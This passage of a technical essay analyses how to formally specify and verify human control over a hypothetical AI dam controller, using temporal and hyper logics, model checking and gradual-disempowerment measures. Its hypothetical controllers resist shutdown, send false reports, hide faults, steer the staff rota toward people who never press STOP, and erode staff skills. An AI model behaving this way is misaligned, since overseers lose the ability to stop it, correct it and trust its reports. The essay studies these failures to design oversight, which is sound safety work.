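No trace property is true of exactly those dams where the operator has options, meaning that more than one gate position is possible. Suppose P were such a property. The operator has options at the dam with working controls, so all of that dam's traces are in P. If we remove every trace except the one in which she orders 2 every hour and the gate stays at 2, the remaining trace is still in P, so the reduced dam also has property P. But only one thing can happen at the reduced dam, so she has no options there, which contradicts the assumption about P.

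The earlier proof about shutdown covered only formulas of linear temporal logic. This one covers every trace property, in whatever language someone writes it.

Reduced dams can easily arise in practice. Programmers often start with a design that permits several behaviours and remove some at each step until they have a working program. Clarkson and Schneider explain that this process, called *refinement*, never breaks a trace property but can break a hyperproperty. Their example is a design that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs don't depend on the secret, so the design is secure. A program that always outputs the secret bit is a legitimate refinement of this design, but it reveals the secret. Similarly, a town might approve a design in which the gate can take any position and receive a controller that always chooses 2. A proof of control for the design doesn't apply to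 the program, so the verifier has to prove control again for the program.

"The gate goes where she orders" is a trace property, and the reduced dam satisfies it because she only ever orders 2. Obedience in this sense only rules out certain traces, while control also requires certain traces to exist. Setting her order by intervention puts the missing orders back into the model, but it assumes that she could really give them.

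Some hyperproperties have the same weakness as trace properties. One example is the condition "if two traces are the same up to some hour and her orders then differ, the gate positions differ an hour later". Two traces are enough to refute it, and Clarkson and Schneider show how to check conditions like this by running copies of a system side by side. For the dam, two copies have 8 × 8 = 64 pairs of states. The check detects the cut line, where different orders lead to the same position. But the reduced dam passes because it has no second trace to compare. A control predicate therefore needs a clause that requires traces to exist, such as "in every state where the controller is running, she can give each of the four orders".

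Logs can confirm such a clause but never refute it. Once an auditor has seen her give all four orders in some state, no later log can overturn the finding. But even if every log so far shows an order for 2, the next one might show an order for 0. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on evidence about the conduct of AI agents, notes that a single trace from a black box generally can't establish a relation between traces, and that knowledge of the system can overcome this limit. For Monday and Tuesday at the dam, an auditor would need a copy of each day's software as well as the logs.

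### Labelling each state with what is possible from it

However, once the model's dynamics are fixed, a verifier can work out what is possible from each state and attach the answer to the state as a label. "People are in control" is then a condition on states, and "every state in the history has the label" is a trace property that ordinary tools can check. The viability kernels used for steering are labels of this kind.

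The reply is correct, and it doesn't contradict the proof. The verifier computes the labels from the full set of traces. If someone then removes traces, the states keep their old labels, which become false. Every state in the reduced dam model still has the label "four positions possible", although only one position is possible now. The label depends on the transition function and the controller's policy, as well as on the values of the model's variables.

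Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result about rewards. An ordinary reward function gives points for the states and actions that actually occur. Skalse and Abate consider tasks such as "you should always be able to return to the start state", which they call *modal* because these tasks concern what is possible. For any one transition function, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies as the modal task does. But no single ordinary reward function does so for every transition function, unless the task does not really depend on what is possible.

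In an example with two dams, a task subtracts a point for each hour in a state from which shutdown is impossible. A repair crew can restore a cut STOP line at Northdam, but nobody can at Southdam. One controller leaves the line alone and another cuts it. Nobody ever attempts a repair, so each controller produces the same trace at both dams, and an ordinary reward has to give it the same score at both. Under the task, however, the two controllers score equally at Northdam, where the crew could have repaired the line, while the first scores higher at Southdam. No ordinary reward can produce both rankings, because its scores are the same at both dams.

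Skalse and Abate don't think it is enough for each dam to have its own suitable reward. To build such a reward, someone has to list every state from which the start is reachable, and a learning system is supposed to work without such detailed knowledge. This objection is weaker for a verifier, which needs a model anyway and can compute the list from it. But the list can go out of date. If an electrician reroutes the STOP line and the model has no variable for the route, some of the labels become wrong even though every variable keeps its value.

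The remedy is to record the wiring in the state. Clarkson and Schneider note that a state can even contain the probabilities of all the possible next steps. Adding a variable for which day's software is installed gives the dam 16 states instead of 8 and makes "Monday's software is running" an ordinary condition on a state. This is enough if the variables cover every change that could affect what is possible and the rules for how those variables change are fixed. But nobody could include every conceivable wiring. With 8 states and five possible operator actions, a table of next states has 40 entries with 8 possible values each, so there are 8⁴⁰, or about 10³⁶, different tables. Someone therefore has to choose which changes to include, and may forget one.

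Recording history in the state is enough to check any rule whose violation happens at a definite time. If STOP must work within two hours, the model can count the hours since the order and flag a violation when the count passes two with the controller still on. A record is not enough for "the controller shuts down eventually", because no finite record can show that shutdown will never come. It also doesn't help with options, since Monday and Tuesday had identical histories. The case of changed wishes does need a record of history, because the steered operator and the informed one now want the same thing.

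### How much decline to allow in the slow hand-over

Let the staff's power be the share of the dam's work that they could do without the controller, measured in drills. It starts at 100%. A town that fears a sudden loss might forbid this power to fall by more than 5% of its current level in a day. If it falls by exactly 5% every day, the rule is never broken, but only 36% (0.95²⁰) is left after twenty days and 10% after forty-five.

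Engineers use a condition of the same form to keep machines safe. In *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a quantity h is at least 0 in every safe state, and each step must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now).

With γ = 0.05 this is the town's rule. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a short proof that after k steps, h is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value, which is never negative. The condition guarantees only this, so it doesn't help if h is power itself, since power can't be negative anyway. It becomes useful if h is the margin above a floor. With a floor of 50%, the margin starts at 50 points. After twenty days of the largest falls allowed, the margin is 18 points and power is at 68%. Power never drops below 50%, however long the falls continue.

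The town could also set a minimum level of power directly, compare power with its level on the first day, or limit the sum of all falls in power. These rules give different results in simple cases.

| Rule | Falls of 5% a day for twenty days | A 10-point dip every winter, regained in spring | One fall of 10 points in a day | Steady at 40% from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls by at most 5% a day | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** | allowed |
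| stays above 70% of its starting level | **forbidden** from day 7 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| stays above a floor of 50% | **forbidden** from day 14 | allowed | allowed | **forbidden** |
| all falls add up to at most 30 points | **forbidden** from day 7 | **forbidden** in the fourth winter | allowed | allowed |

The daily limit gets the slow hand-over wrong and forbids a single fall that may do no harm. It also depends on how finely the town divides up the work. If the work consists of 30 skills and the staff lose one a day, the rule happens to stop them at 19, because losing one of 19 skills would exceed the 5% limit. If the town divides the same work into 300 small tasks and the staff lose one a day, the rule doesn't stop them until they have only 19 tasks left, about 6% of the total.

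Comparing power with its starting level works well for a dam whose staff were competent at the start, but a dam that was badly run from the first day also passes. The starting level also has to stay fixed. If each software update starts a new comparison, three updates that each keep 70% of the previous level can take power to 0.7³, or 34%, of its original level without breaking the rule. A baseline that moves at every step is worse. Krakovna and colleagues' comparison with doing nothing shows no loss if the controller automatically takes over whatever the staff leave undone, just as it showed none for the unoiled crank.

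Under the limit on total decline, a harmless seasonal pattern counts against the town. But the limit also requires someone to keep a running total, which is useful once several AI systems are involved. For one dam, a fixed floor is the best of the four, if the town has a reason for the level it chooses.

The barrier condition can guarantee a floor only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies the condition. If staff retire faster than the town can train new ones, every controller violates the condition, and the town has to hire people before it can certify anything.

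### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a whole society could go through something like the slow hand-over without any AI system seizing power. People influence economies, states and cultures explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems have so far needed human labour and thought. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers can't ignore them entirely, whereas one funded by oil revenue depends on them less. If AI replaces people in most of these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Because money buys political influence and politics reshapes the economy, the losses reinforce one another until people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes.

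Their most awkward claim for anyone writing specifications is that this drift can happen while every AI system meets its own specification. Reductions allowed by the 5% rule compound across systems as well as across days. If twenty AI systems each pass a test that lets them reduce people's power by 5%, together they can leave people with about 36% of the power they started with. A limit on decline therefore has to cover all systems together, and regulators would have to check each new system against how much of that limit the earlier ones have left.

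The choice of quantity can matter more than the choice of rule. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *absolute* disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from *relative* disempowerment, in which they stay wealthy but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct all of an economy of 100 units. The economy then doubles every year, but people still direct only 100 units. Their resources never fall, which satisfies all four rules forever, but after ten years they direct only about 0.1% of the economy. If we measure their power as a share of the economy, it halves every year. That soon breaks every rule except the daily limit, which still holds because halving over a year means falling by only about 0.2% a day.

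Kulveit and colleagues call people's loss of influence an enormous loss of potential, even if nobody becomes poorer. Someone who cares only about living standards might not mind that, but the same paper gives a reason to doubt that people would stay comfortable. AI systems that command most of the economy could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. A guaranteed minimum of resources is hard to defend once people have little influence over whoever is supposed to enforce it, so a share is the safer measure of power wherever people and AI systems compete for the same things.

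The town can measure it by switching the controller off for a day and seeing how the staff manage, but nobody can do this with an economy. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that many social systems have no external reference point, and suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. A few quantities have long records that provide a baseline. For example, labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A rule that let it fall each year by 5% of the previous year's level would let it reach 22% after twenty years.

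Meeting a floor on people's power in one area can also lower their power in another. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it protects their purchasing power but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. A floor on income therefore needs to be paired with a floor on political influence.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, the decline might stop well above any sensible floor. A specification can include a floor without settling whether progress will stall, because the floor sacrifices little value while power stays far above it. It sacrifices much more when it starts to bind, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and states to try harder to get round a limit the more value it sacrifices.

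### Lapse and loss

Let c be a control predicate that is true or false in each state. A state is a *loss* if c is false there and stays false on every path from it, written AG ¬c in CTL. It is a *lapse* if c is false there but at least one path leads to a state where c is true, written ¬c ∧ EF c. For example, a state in which the STOP line has been cut is a lapse if someone can repair the line, and a loss otherwise.

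Whether a state is a lapse or a loss depends on the wiring as well as the variables. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reaches the same conclusion in words: describing people's present situation can't establish that it is irreversible. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and permanently lost any realistic means of restoring it. Failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Even an endless trace without recovery doesn't prove it, since a town that never repairs its line is without control forever but could have regained it in any week.

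The definition of a lapse, like EF off, counts paths that need the controller's help. A specification should therefore also use the coalition operator to check whether people can force the return themselves.

| State of the STOP line | Control returns on some path | People can force its return |
|---|---|---|
| cut, and the town's crew can mend it | yes | yes |
| cut, and only the controller can restore it | yes | no |
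| destroyed, and nobody can replace it | no | no |

If the controller's policy is unknown, the state in the middle row deserves the same treatment as a loss.

A remote chance of recovery also makes a loss count as a lapse. If the line has a one-in-a-million chance of being restored each day, control is practically certain to return eventually in a model with no end, but the chance that it returns within ten years is 0.4%. A usable definition needs a deadline and a probability threshold. For example, a state could count as a loss if people's best chance of regaining control within ten years is below 1%.

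A deadline also makes the question easier to answer. No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will *ever* break Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility, but an efficient randomised one can decide whether it does so within a fixed number of steps. "Control never returns" is presumably undecidable for arbitrary programs too. It can be decided in a finite model like the dam's, because the verifier can work backwards from the states where c is true.

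The town can use the boundary between lapse and loss to justify its choice of floor. Suppose the staff can relearn what they have forgotten as long as they can still do a third of the work, but below that nobody is left to teach the rest. Under the 5% rule, power can fall below a third on day 22. A floor of 50% leaves some room for error. If something goes wrong at the floor and power then falls by 5% a day, it drops below a third on the eighth day, so the town should hold drills at least weekly. Kulveit and colleagues list the corresponding thresholds for whole societies as an open research question.

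### Comparing histories in one formula

Some requirements compare one course of events with another, so labels on states can't express them. In CTL and ATL, each new quantifier drops the previous quantifier's path, so a formula can't refer to both. *Hyperlogics* keep both paths by naming them. HyperLTL, for instance, adds named paths to linear temporal logic and can require that any two paths with the same public inputs have the same public outputs.

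In *A Temporal Logic for Strategic Hyperproperties*, Beutner and Finkbeiner (2021) object that HyperLTL treats a system as either fully controllable or fully adversarial. In their example, a scheduler passes each incoming number to one of two programs. One leaks information if the number is odd, the other if it is even. For any complete sequence of numbers, some path avoids every leak, so the usual HyperLTL condition is met. But a real scheduler has to choose before it sees the next number, so no strategy can guarantee that it always chooses correctly. An operator who has to set the gate tonight without knowing whether a storm is coming has the same problem.

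Their logic, HyperATL\*, lets a group's strategy produce a named path. For the dam, one can write

∀π. ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩π′. G(the gate is in the same position on π and π′).

This means that whatever sequence of gate positions the dam can produce, the operator has a plan that reproduces it, no matter what anyone else does. It is true with Monday's software installed and false if the controller is free to move the gate as it likes. It is also true of the reduced dam, which has only one sequence to reproduce, so the specification needs a second clause:

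∃π. ∃π′. F(the gate is in different positions on π and π′).

Together, the clauses require that the gate has more than one possible history and that the operator can choose which one occurs. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by controlling a gate.

Beutner and Finkbeiner (2023) prove in *HyperATL* that a computer can check any formula of the logic on a finite model. The check can take a lot of computing time, because each strategy quantifier can make the problem doubly exponentially larger. For a sense of scale, the dam has only 8 states, and 2 to the power 2⁸ is about 10⁷⁷. Their prototype checks a restricted set of formulas on small systems.

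Hyper Strategy Logic, which Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024), in *Hyper Strategy Logic*, introduced, names the strategies as well as the paths. It can express that a plan reaches a goal at least as fast as any other course of events, which neither HyperATL\* nor ordinary strategy logic can. Let π be the path on which the operator follows plan x and the controller follows y, and π′ the path on which they follow a and b:

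∃x. ∀y. ∀a. ∀b. (not off on π′) U (off on π).

The operator can then stop the controller as quickly as the dam allows, whatever the controller does. A controller that could comply within an hour but can stall for two fails this test. A fixed two-hour deadline would let it pass, and someone would have to choose that deadline.

Hyper Strategy Logic can also require uniform strategies, because taking the same action whenever two histories look the same is a comparison between paths. This covers the false reports, but no algorithm can check every formula of the logic. Beutner and Finkbeiner identify a large fragment that a computer can always check, in which each named strategy helps to produce only one path. The formula about speed falls within this fragment, but their general method for handling limited information does not. When one formula contains another, their algorithm first labels the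 states in which the inner formula is true, so only the clauses that compare histories need the extra computation.

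## Combining the conditions and checking them against a model

None of the conditions so far classifies all nine versions of the dam correctly. But they misclassify different versions, so a specification can do better by requiring several of them at once.

### One specification for the dam

The controller has to meet all six clauses below in every state the dam can reach. The numbers are examples, and the town would have to choose its own.

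| Clause | Condition | Case it is there for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Override | If the verifier sets the order to STOP, then with probability at least 0.9999 the controller is off within two hours and the valley stays dry until then. | Cut line, Right guess |
| 2. Cost of stopping | In every situation, stopping costs the town at most 1 more than it would at a well-kept dam with trained staff. | Costly stop |
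| 3. Reachable outcomes | The operator's goal-based power is at most 0.5 bits below what she would have with a controller that obeys orders and maintains the crank. | Right guess with a working STOP; must let Drought pass |
| 4. Board | At least two members are free, and any two free members can force a STOP with a plan that depends only on what they see. | Captured board |
| 5. True reports | Seeing the river and the plans directly would be worth at most 0.05 per plan more to her than the controller's reports. | False reports |
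| 6. Total decline | The share of the dam's work that staff can do without the controller stays within 30 points of its first-day level. | Slow hand-over |

In clause 1, "off" includes a trained person at a working crank. A newer version of Nayebi's off-switch test no longer passes every switch, because it counts a state as shut down only if the agent itself is off.

Clauses 2 and 5 use the scale from the morning plans, on which a sound plan is worth +1 and a faulty one −10. Stopping with a rusted crank loses 5 points, so it fails clause 2. Under clause 5, the controller can hide faults in at most one plan in 200, which withholds information worth 0.005 × 10 = 0.05 per plan. The controller that hid faults in 5% of plans met the vigilance condition, but it fails clause 5 because it withholds information worth 0.5 per plan.

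Clause 3 isn't needed for any of the nine cases, because other clauses already reject every case it would reject. It is meant for a controller that obeys STOP but ignores every other order, so that the operator loses 2 bits. Clause 6 always compares with the first day, so a software update can't restart the count, and it covers all the AI systems at the dam together. If the staff start with 30 skills and lose one a day, they have 67% left on day 10, and the clause fails while they can still relearn the ones they lost.

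The controller has to meet every clause, so better reports can't make up for a broken STOP. Requiring all of them also causes more false alarms. If each of the six clauses independently rejected a harmless controller 5% of the time, together they would reject it 26% of the time.

### The definitions against the nine cases

Each cell below shows whether people are in control under a given definition, with wrong answers in bold. For the power measures, a "yes" requires at least 1 bit. The slow hand-over is on its last day, the controller has won over two board members, and "off" means the same as in clause 1. Where STOP works, it cuts the power by a route the controller can't reach.

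| Definition | Working controls | Cut line | False reports | Changed wishes | Costly stop | Right guess | Slow hand-over | Drought | Captured board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Intended verdict* | yes | no | no | no (disputed) | no | no (disputed) | no | yes | no |
| Empowerment over the flow | yes | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** | **no** | **yes** |
| Goal-based power, with her trust modelled | yes | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** | **no** | **yes** |
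| Policies people can install | yes | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** | yes | no |
| Steering against any controller, true state known | yes | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Obedience, vigilance and caution | yes | no | **yes**, if faults are rare | **yes** | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Switch works in every state | yes | no | **yes** | **yes** | no | no | no | yes | **yes** |
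| Free people can force the right flow, given what they see | yes | no | no | **yes** | no | no | no | **no** | no |
| Limit on total decline alone | yes | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | **yes** | no | yes | **yes** |
| All six clauses | yes | no | no | **yes** | no | no | no | yes | no |

The combined specification may get only one case wrong, changed wishes. A penalty for drift in people's values would flag this case, but it would also rule out the controller that showed the operator the flood records. A town that thinks the operator has lost control in this case needs a seventh clause about how the controller may influence her.

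One such clause is easy to check. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI suggest proving that an AI system's answer is the only correct one, so that it can't hide messages in its choice of answer. If the hourly report's format allowed only one correct report, the controller could choose only whether to send it, which is 1 bit of influence an hour. A choice among 1,024 correct wordings would give it 10 bits, and some of those wordings might flatter her. But a controller restricted this way can't answer her questions.

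The verdict on the captured board is correct but less secure than it looks, because clause 4 depends on a list of free members that is simply given. A member whom the controller has flattered for months is in much the same position as the operator in Changed wishes. If the town can't tell when influence has taken away the operator's control, it also can't tell which members belong on the list.

The milder version of Right guess, in which STOP works, also remains disputed. Clause 3 rejects it, but someone who thinks Pettit's virtual control is enough could calculate clause 3 from the operator's wishes instead of her orders.

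### What checking costs

*Model checking* is using a computer to decide whether a formula is true of a finite model. The amount of computation this takes depends heavily on what the people in the model can see and remember.

If everyone sees the true state, the time needed to check a formula of alternating-time logic (ATL) grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the known checking times for richer logics. ATL\* can require a single plan to meet any combination of conditions over time, such as "the valley stays dry, and every STOP order takes effect", and checking it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For full strategy logic, no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the checking time.

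The same paper presents a tool for ATL\* and finds that it checks finite runs much faster than infinite ones. For finite runs, the tool first discards every state in which the run has finished with the goal unmet. It then repeatedly discards states from which the group can't guarantee staying in the remaining states. A proof about the next 24 hours therefore takes less computation than a proof about all time, and it is also easier to believe.

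Some numerical requirements add little to the worst-case complexity of checking. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds conditions on a single long-run average, such as the average flow into the ditches, and proves that checking stays in the same doubly exponential class as ATL\*. Bollig and Függer (2026), in *Agent-Alternation-Free Epistemic Metric Temporal Logic with Past*, study requirements that combine knowledge with deadlines, such as "the operator knows within an hour that the plan was faulty", for observers who remember everything they have seen. Checking these requirements can take exponential memory even if formulas never nest one person's knowledge inside another's, as in "the operator knows that the engineer knows".

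Clause 4 is even harder to check, because it concerns two people who see different things, remember them and have to act together. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* that no algorithm can correctly check conditions of this kind for every finite model. Theirs was the first published proof of the result, which others had announced earlier based on unpublished work.

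The proof turns an arbitrary computer program, written as a Turing machine, into a game with three players. The third player's moves split the course of events into many branches, and each branch stands for a cell of the machine's tape or a gap between cells. Each of the other two players sees only one fact about the state, so neighbouring branches look the same to one of them. A player must act the same way in branches that look the same to that player, and this passes information along the tape. A wrong move leads to an error state. The two players can avoid the error state forever if and only if the machine never halts, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether it halts. The dam's clause has the same structure, with two board members as these two players and the controller as the third.

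The theorem leaves open whether the question can be settled for one particular dam, but it means that a general-purpose verifier may run forever on some models. The town should therefore choose a version of clause 4 that avoids this problem. It has at least four options.

The check could ignore memory. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for people who see only part of the state and remember nothing. It guesses a plan that takes the same action in all states that look the same to them, deletes the moves the plan never uses, and checks the remaining model with CTL. The algorithm always finishes, but it rejects the operator who would try one wire and then the other, because she has to remember which one she tried. Recording her recent observations in the state gives her a limited memory. A log of the last three dial readings has 4³ = 64 possible contents, so the dam's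 8 states become at most 512.

It could also arrange what people see. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall* that checking is possible again when observations are hierarchical, meaning that people can be ordered so that each sees everything the next one sees. The chair of the board might see all the instruments, the deputy most of them and the third member only the dial. The simplest hierarchy gives everyone the same panel, but then one false reading misleads the whole board.

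A third option is to set a deadline. Within two hours there are only finitely many histories, so there are only finitely many plans to try. The last option is to check the staff's written manual instead of asking whether some plan exists. This is probably the best choice for a real dam, since the board cannot use a plan that only the verifier has found until somebody tells them about it.

### When the controller can be any program

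A second impossibility result concerns the AI system rather than the people. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break Nayebi's conditions for corrigibility. Given any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing harmful while it runs P, then commits one forbidden act if P halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such an agent ever misbehaves could also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible. Nayebi has in mind an agent whose code an attacker has rewritten, so that nobody can assume anything about it.

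Nayebi lists three ways to respond to this result: restrict which agents people may build, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi doubts that people will accept such restrictions and adopts the other two approaches, checking only a limited number of steps. The randomised test for a fixed horizon can also keep the agent's internal details private, revealing only whether it is safe.

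The test's definition of "safe" requires the probability of a violation within the horizon to be exactly zero. Random trials can't establish that, but they can put an upper bound on the probability. To be 95% confident that a controller fails to stop in at most one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a failure. Even then, the tester learns little about whether the controller misbehaves only on a certain date, unless some of the runs use that date.

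A proof that covers only a short horizon can still be useful if somebody renews it. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless a new proof is ready. They also describe a design with an advanced controller and a simple backup. The verifier has to show only that, for the next couple of steps, the advanced controller keeps the system where the backup could still take over, not that it is always safe. At the dam, the backup could be the staff at the crank.

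A chain of short proofs has two weaknesses. First, if each daily proof leaves a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 31%. Second, clause 6 catches the slow hand-over only if the first-day level carries over from one proof to the next.

### What the proof rests on

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where it can't be exact. They accept that one model may treat machinery rigorously and people more loosely. The six clauses depend on the model of people to very different degrees. Clause 1 needs almost no model of the operator because the verifier sets her order, although the deadline assumes that she notices a problem within an hour. Clause 6 relies on drills, which the town can observe. Clauses 3 and 5 depend on how she reads the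 reports and what she does next.

A small error there can reverse the result. If the operator sees through false reports with probability q, her goal-based power is log₂(1 + 3q²). Clause 3 requires at least 1.5 bits at this dam, so q must be at least 0.78. A modeller who estimates q at 0.8 will pass the controller on this clause, while one who estimates it at 0.7 will reject it. Few people could say which estimate is right, and a company that wants to sell the controller has a reason to prefer the higher one. Heitzig and Potham warn of this kind of "wishful thinking", in which a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour makes people look more powerful than they are.

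Allowing for every possible behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because the set would include an operator who reads gauges correctly but distrusts every report. Even an honest controller would fail clause 5 with that operator.

A missing channel is more serious than a wrong number. Suppose the controller also drafts the staff rota, and the model has no variable for who is on shift. The controller gets more reward when nobody stops it, so it learns to give the night shift to people who never press STOP. All six clauses are still true in the model and the proof is still valid, but it no longer applies to the dam. The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ doesn't help, because it requires the model to have only a small probability of being wrong at each step, but a controller that gains from a missing channel makes the model wrong every night.

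Critics of guaranteed safe AI make a similar complaint about the whole programme, doubting that anyone can build a trustworthy model of human psychology or write a specification that stops an AI system from exploiting it. Advocates reply that a model needs to be sound rather than precise. For example, "the river rises by at most 2 units an hour" can be true and enough for a proof without predicting the river's level. They would also run a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to the backup when they differ.

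These are good answers for rivers and gates. But the advocates also say that their approach suits well-understood systems such as electricity grids better than chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. This is a large limitation for a definition of control, because false reports, changed wishes and captured board members all depend on individual people. It makes sense to prove the clauses about switches, power lines and cranks, and to use drills and planted faults to test the clauses about people, without calling the test results a proof.

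### Searching for missing channels

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, can help find what a model leaves out. In their basic set-up, people are the controller and the AI system is part of the process they control. An analyst first names the outcomes to prevent and the states that lead to them, then diagrams every order and piece of feedback that passes between people and machines. Next, the analyst asks how each order could be unsafe and traces each answer back to its causes.

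An order can be unsafe in four ways. For STOP, each of them suggests something the dam's model may lack.

| What goes wrong with STOP | A possible cause outside the model | What to add to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody sends it when the town needs it | the controller drafts the rota | who is on shift, and who decides |
| Somebody sends it when there is no need | a contractor's test message reaches the live line | everyone who can send STOP |
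| It comes too late | the call that wakes the engineer goes through the controller's server | the telephone system |
| It doesn't last long enough | a nightly update switches the controller back on | the update program |

The causes may lie in the operator's instructions, her understanding of the dam, the equipment that carries out her orders, the sensors, or delays between them. Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent, because AI systems can act much faster than people. They also point out that an accident can happen when every part works as designed. The rota is an example, since the software, the staff and the STOP line all work as they should.

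Barrett and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their table of causes omits groups of AI systems working together and people who deliberately help an AI system escape control. They leave open whether the method works for systems far more intelligent than people, but suggest that it might at least show designers that a system is uncontrollable and that they shouldn't build it.

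The town could roughly estimate how many channels are missing by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 20 channels, the other finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. Together the teams have found 23, so about two are probably missing. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same things, which makes this estimate too low.

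### A limit or a goal

A designer can use a measure of control as a limit the AI system must respect while doing its ordinary job, or as the goal it maximises. Heitzig and Potham mention limits, such as a rule that people's long-term power must never fall below its starting level, but note that this rule may be impossible to satisfy. They use the measure as a goal instead, but soften the maximisation by having the AI system take each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits. If β is 0, the system chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always takes the top-scoring action.

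The softening is a precaution against errors in the measure. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some subtle aspects of power, which full maximisation could push to undesirable extremes. But an AI system that barely maximises will often take harmful actions that correctly receive low scores. Suppose the dam controller has 1,000 ordinary actions that score 2 bits and 1,000 harmful ones that score 0. One further action mistakenly scores 3 bits because it takes the gate away from the operator and gives her a lamp with eight colours.

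| β | Ordinary action | Harmful action | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.9% | 20.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 49.4% | almost never | 50.6% |
| 20 | 0.1% | almost never | 99.9% |

The best β in this example is about 3.7, which still leaves a nearly 2% chance that any one choice is bad. Finding this value requires knowing how many mistaken scores there are and how large they are.

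The same flawed measure does less damage when it is used as a limit. A floor of 1.5 bits rejects all the harmful actions and accepts the ordinary ones and the lamp. The controller then has no reason to prefer the lamp, because it gains nothing from a score above the floor. If it chose at random among the accepted actions, it would pick the lamp once in 1,001 times. Dalrymple and colleagues make the general point that it should be possible to satisfy a specification completely, because this relieves the pressure to optimise.

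The abandoned formula for power shows how much it matters whether a controller has to maximise a score or only reach a set level. Under that formula, an obedient controller scored about a hundredth as much as one that flooded the valley. A controller that maximised the score would therefore cause floods, while one that only had to match the obedient controller's score could do so by obeying.

A controller can still exploit a limit when doing so helps with its ordinary job. If a working gate is expensive to maintain and a lamp is cheap, a controller trying to save money will choose the lamp, because it also meets the floor. Unlike an error in a goal, which matters wherever it raises the score, an error in a limit therefore matters where violating the limit's intent helps the controller do its job.

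Maximising power can also have unwelcome effects when the measure works as intended. Heitzig and Potham expect that their AI system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them coordinate. It might also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance through discoveries only it can understand. They suggest a penalty for the first problem and call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

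Nayebi's five weighted scores lie between the two uses, because the safety scores are weighted so heavily that they act almost like limits. In practice the system has to learn these scores, and the guarantee weakens quickly as errors accumulate. The bound on the chance of a violation multiplies the error by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,000 steps, that factor is about 2.3 million. Even if the other constant in the bound is only 1, an error of one in a million puts the bound above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

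Limits, unlike goals, give the controller no reason to prefer one action to another when every action breaks them. This would happen with clause 2 if a flood destroyed the crank. A controller that maximised people's power would at least try to get the crank repaired. The town can add an emergency rule that, until all six clauses are true again, the controller may only hold the gate at a safe position, report what is broken and carry out the staff's orders.
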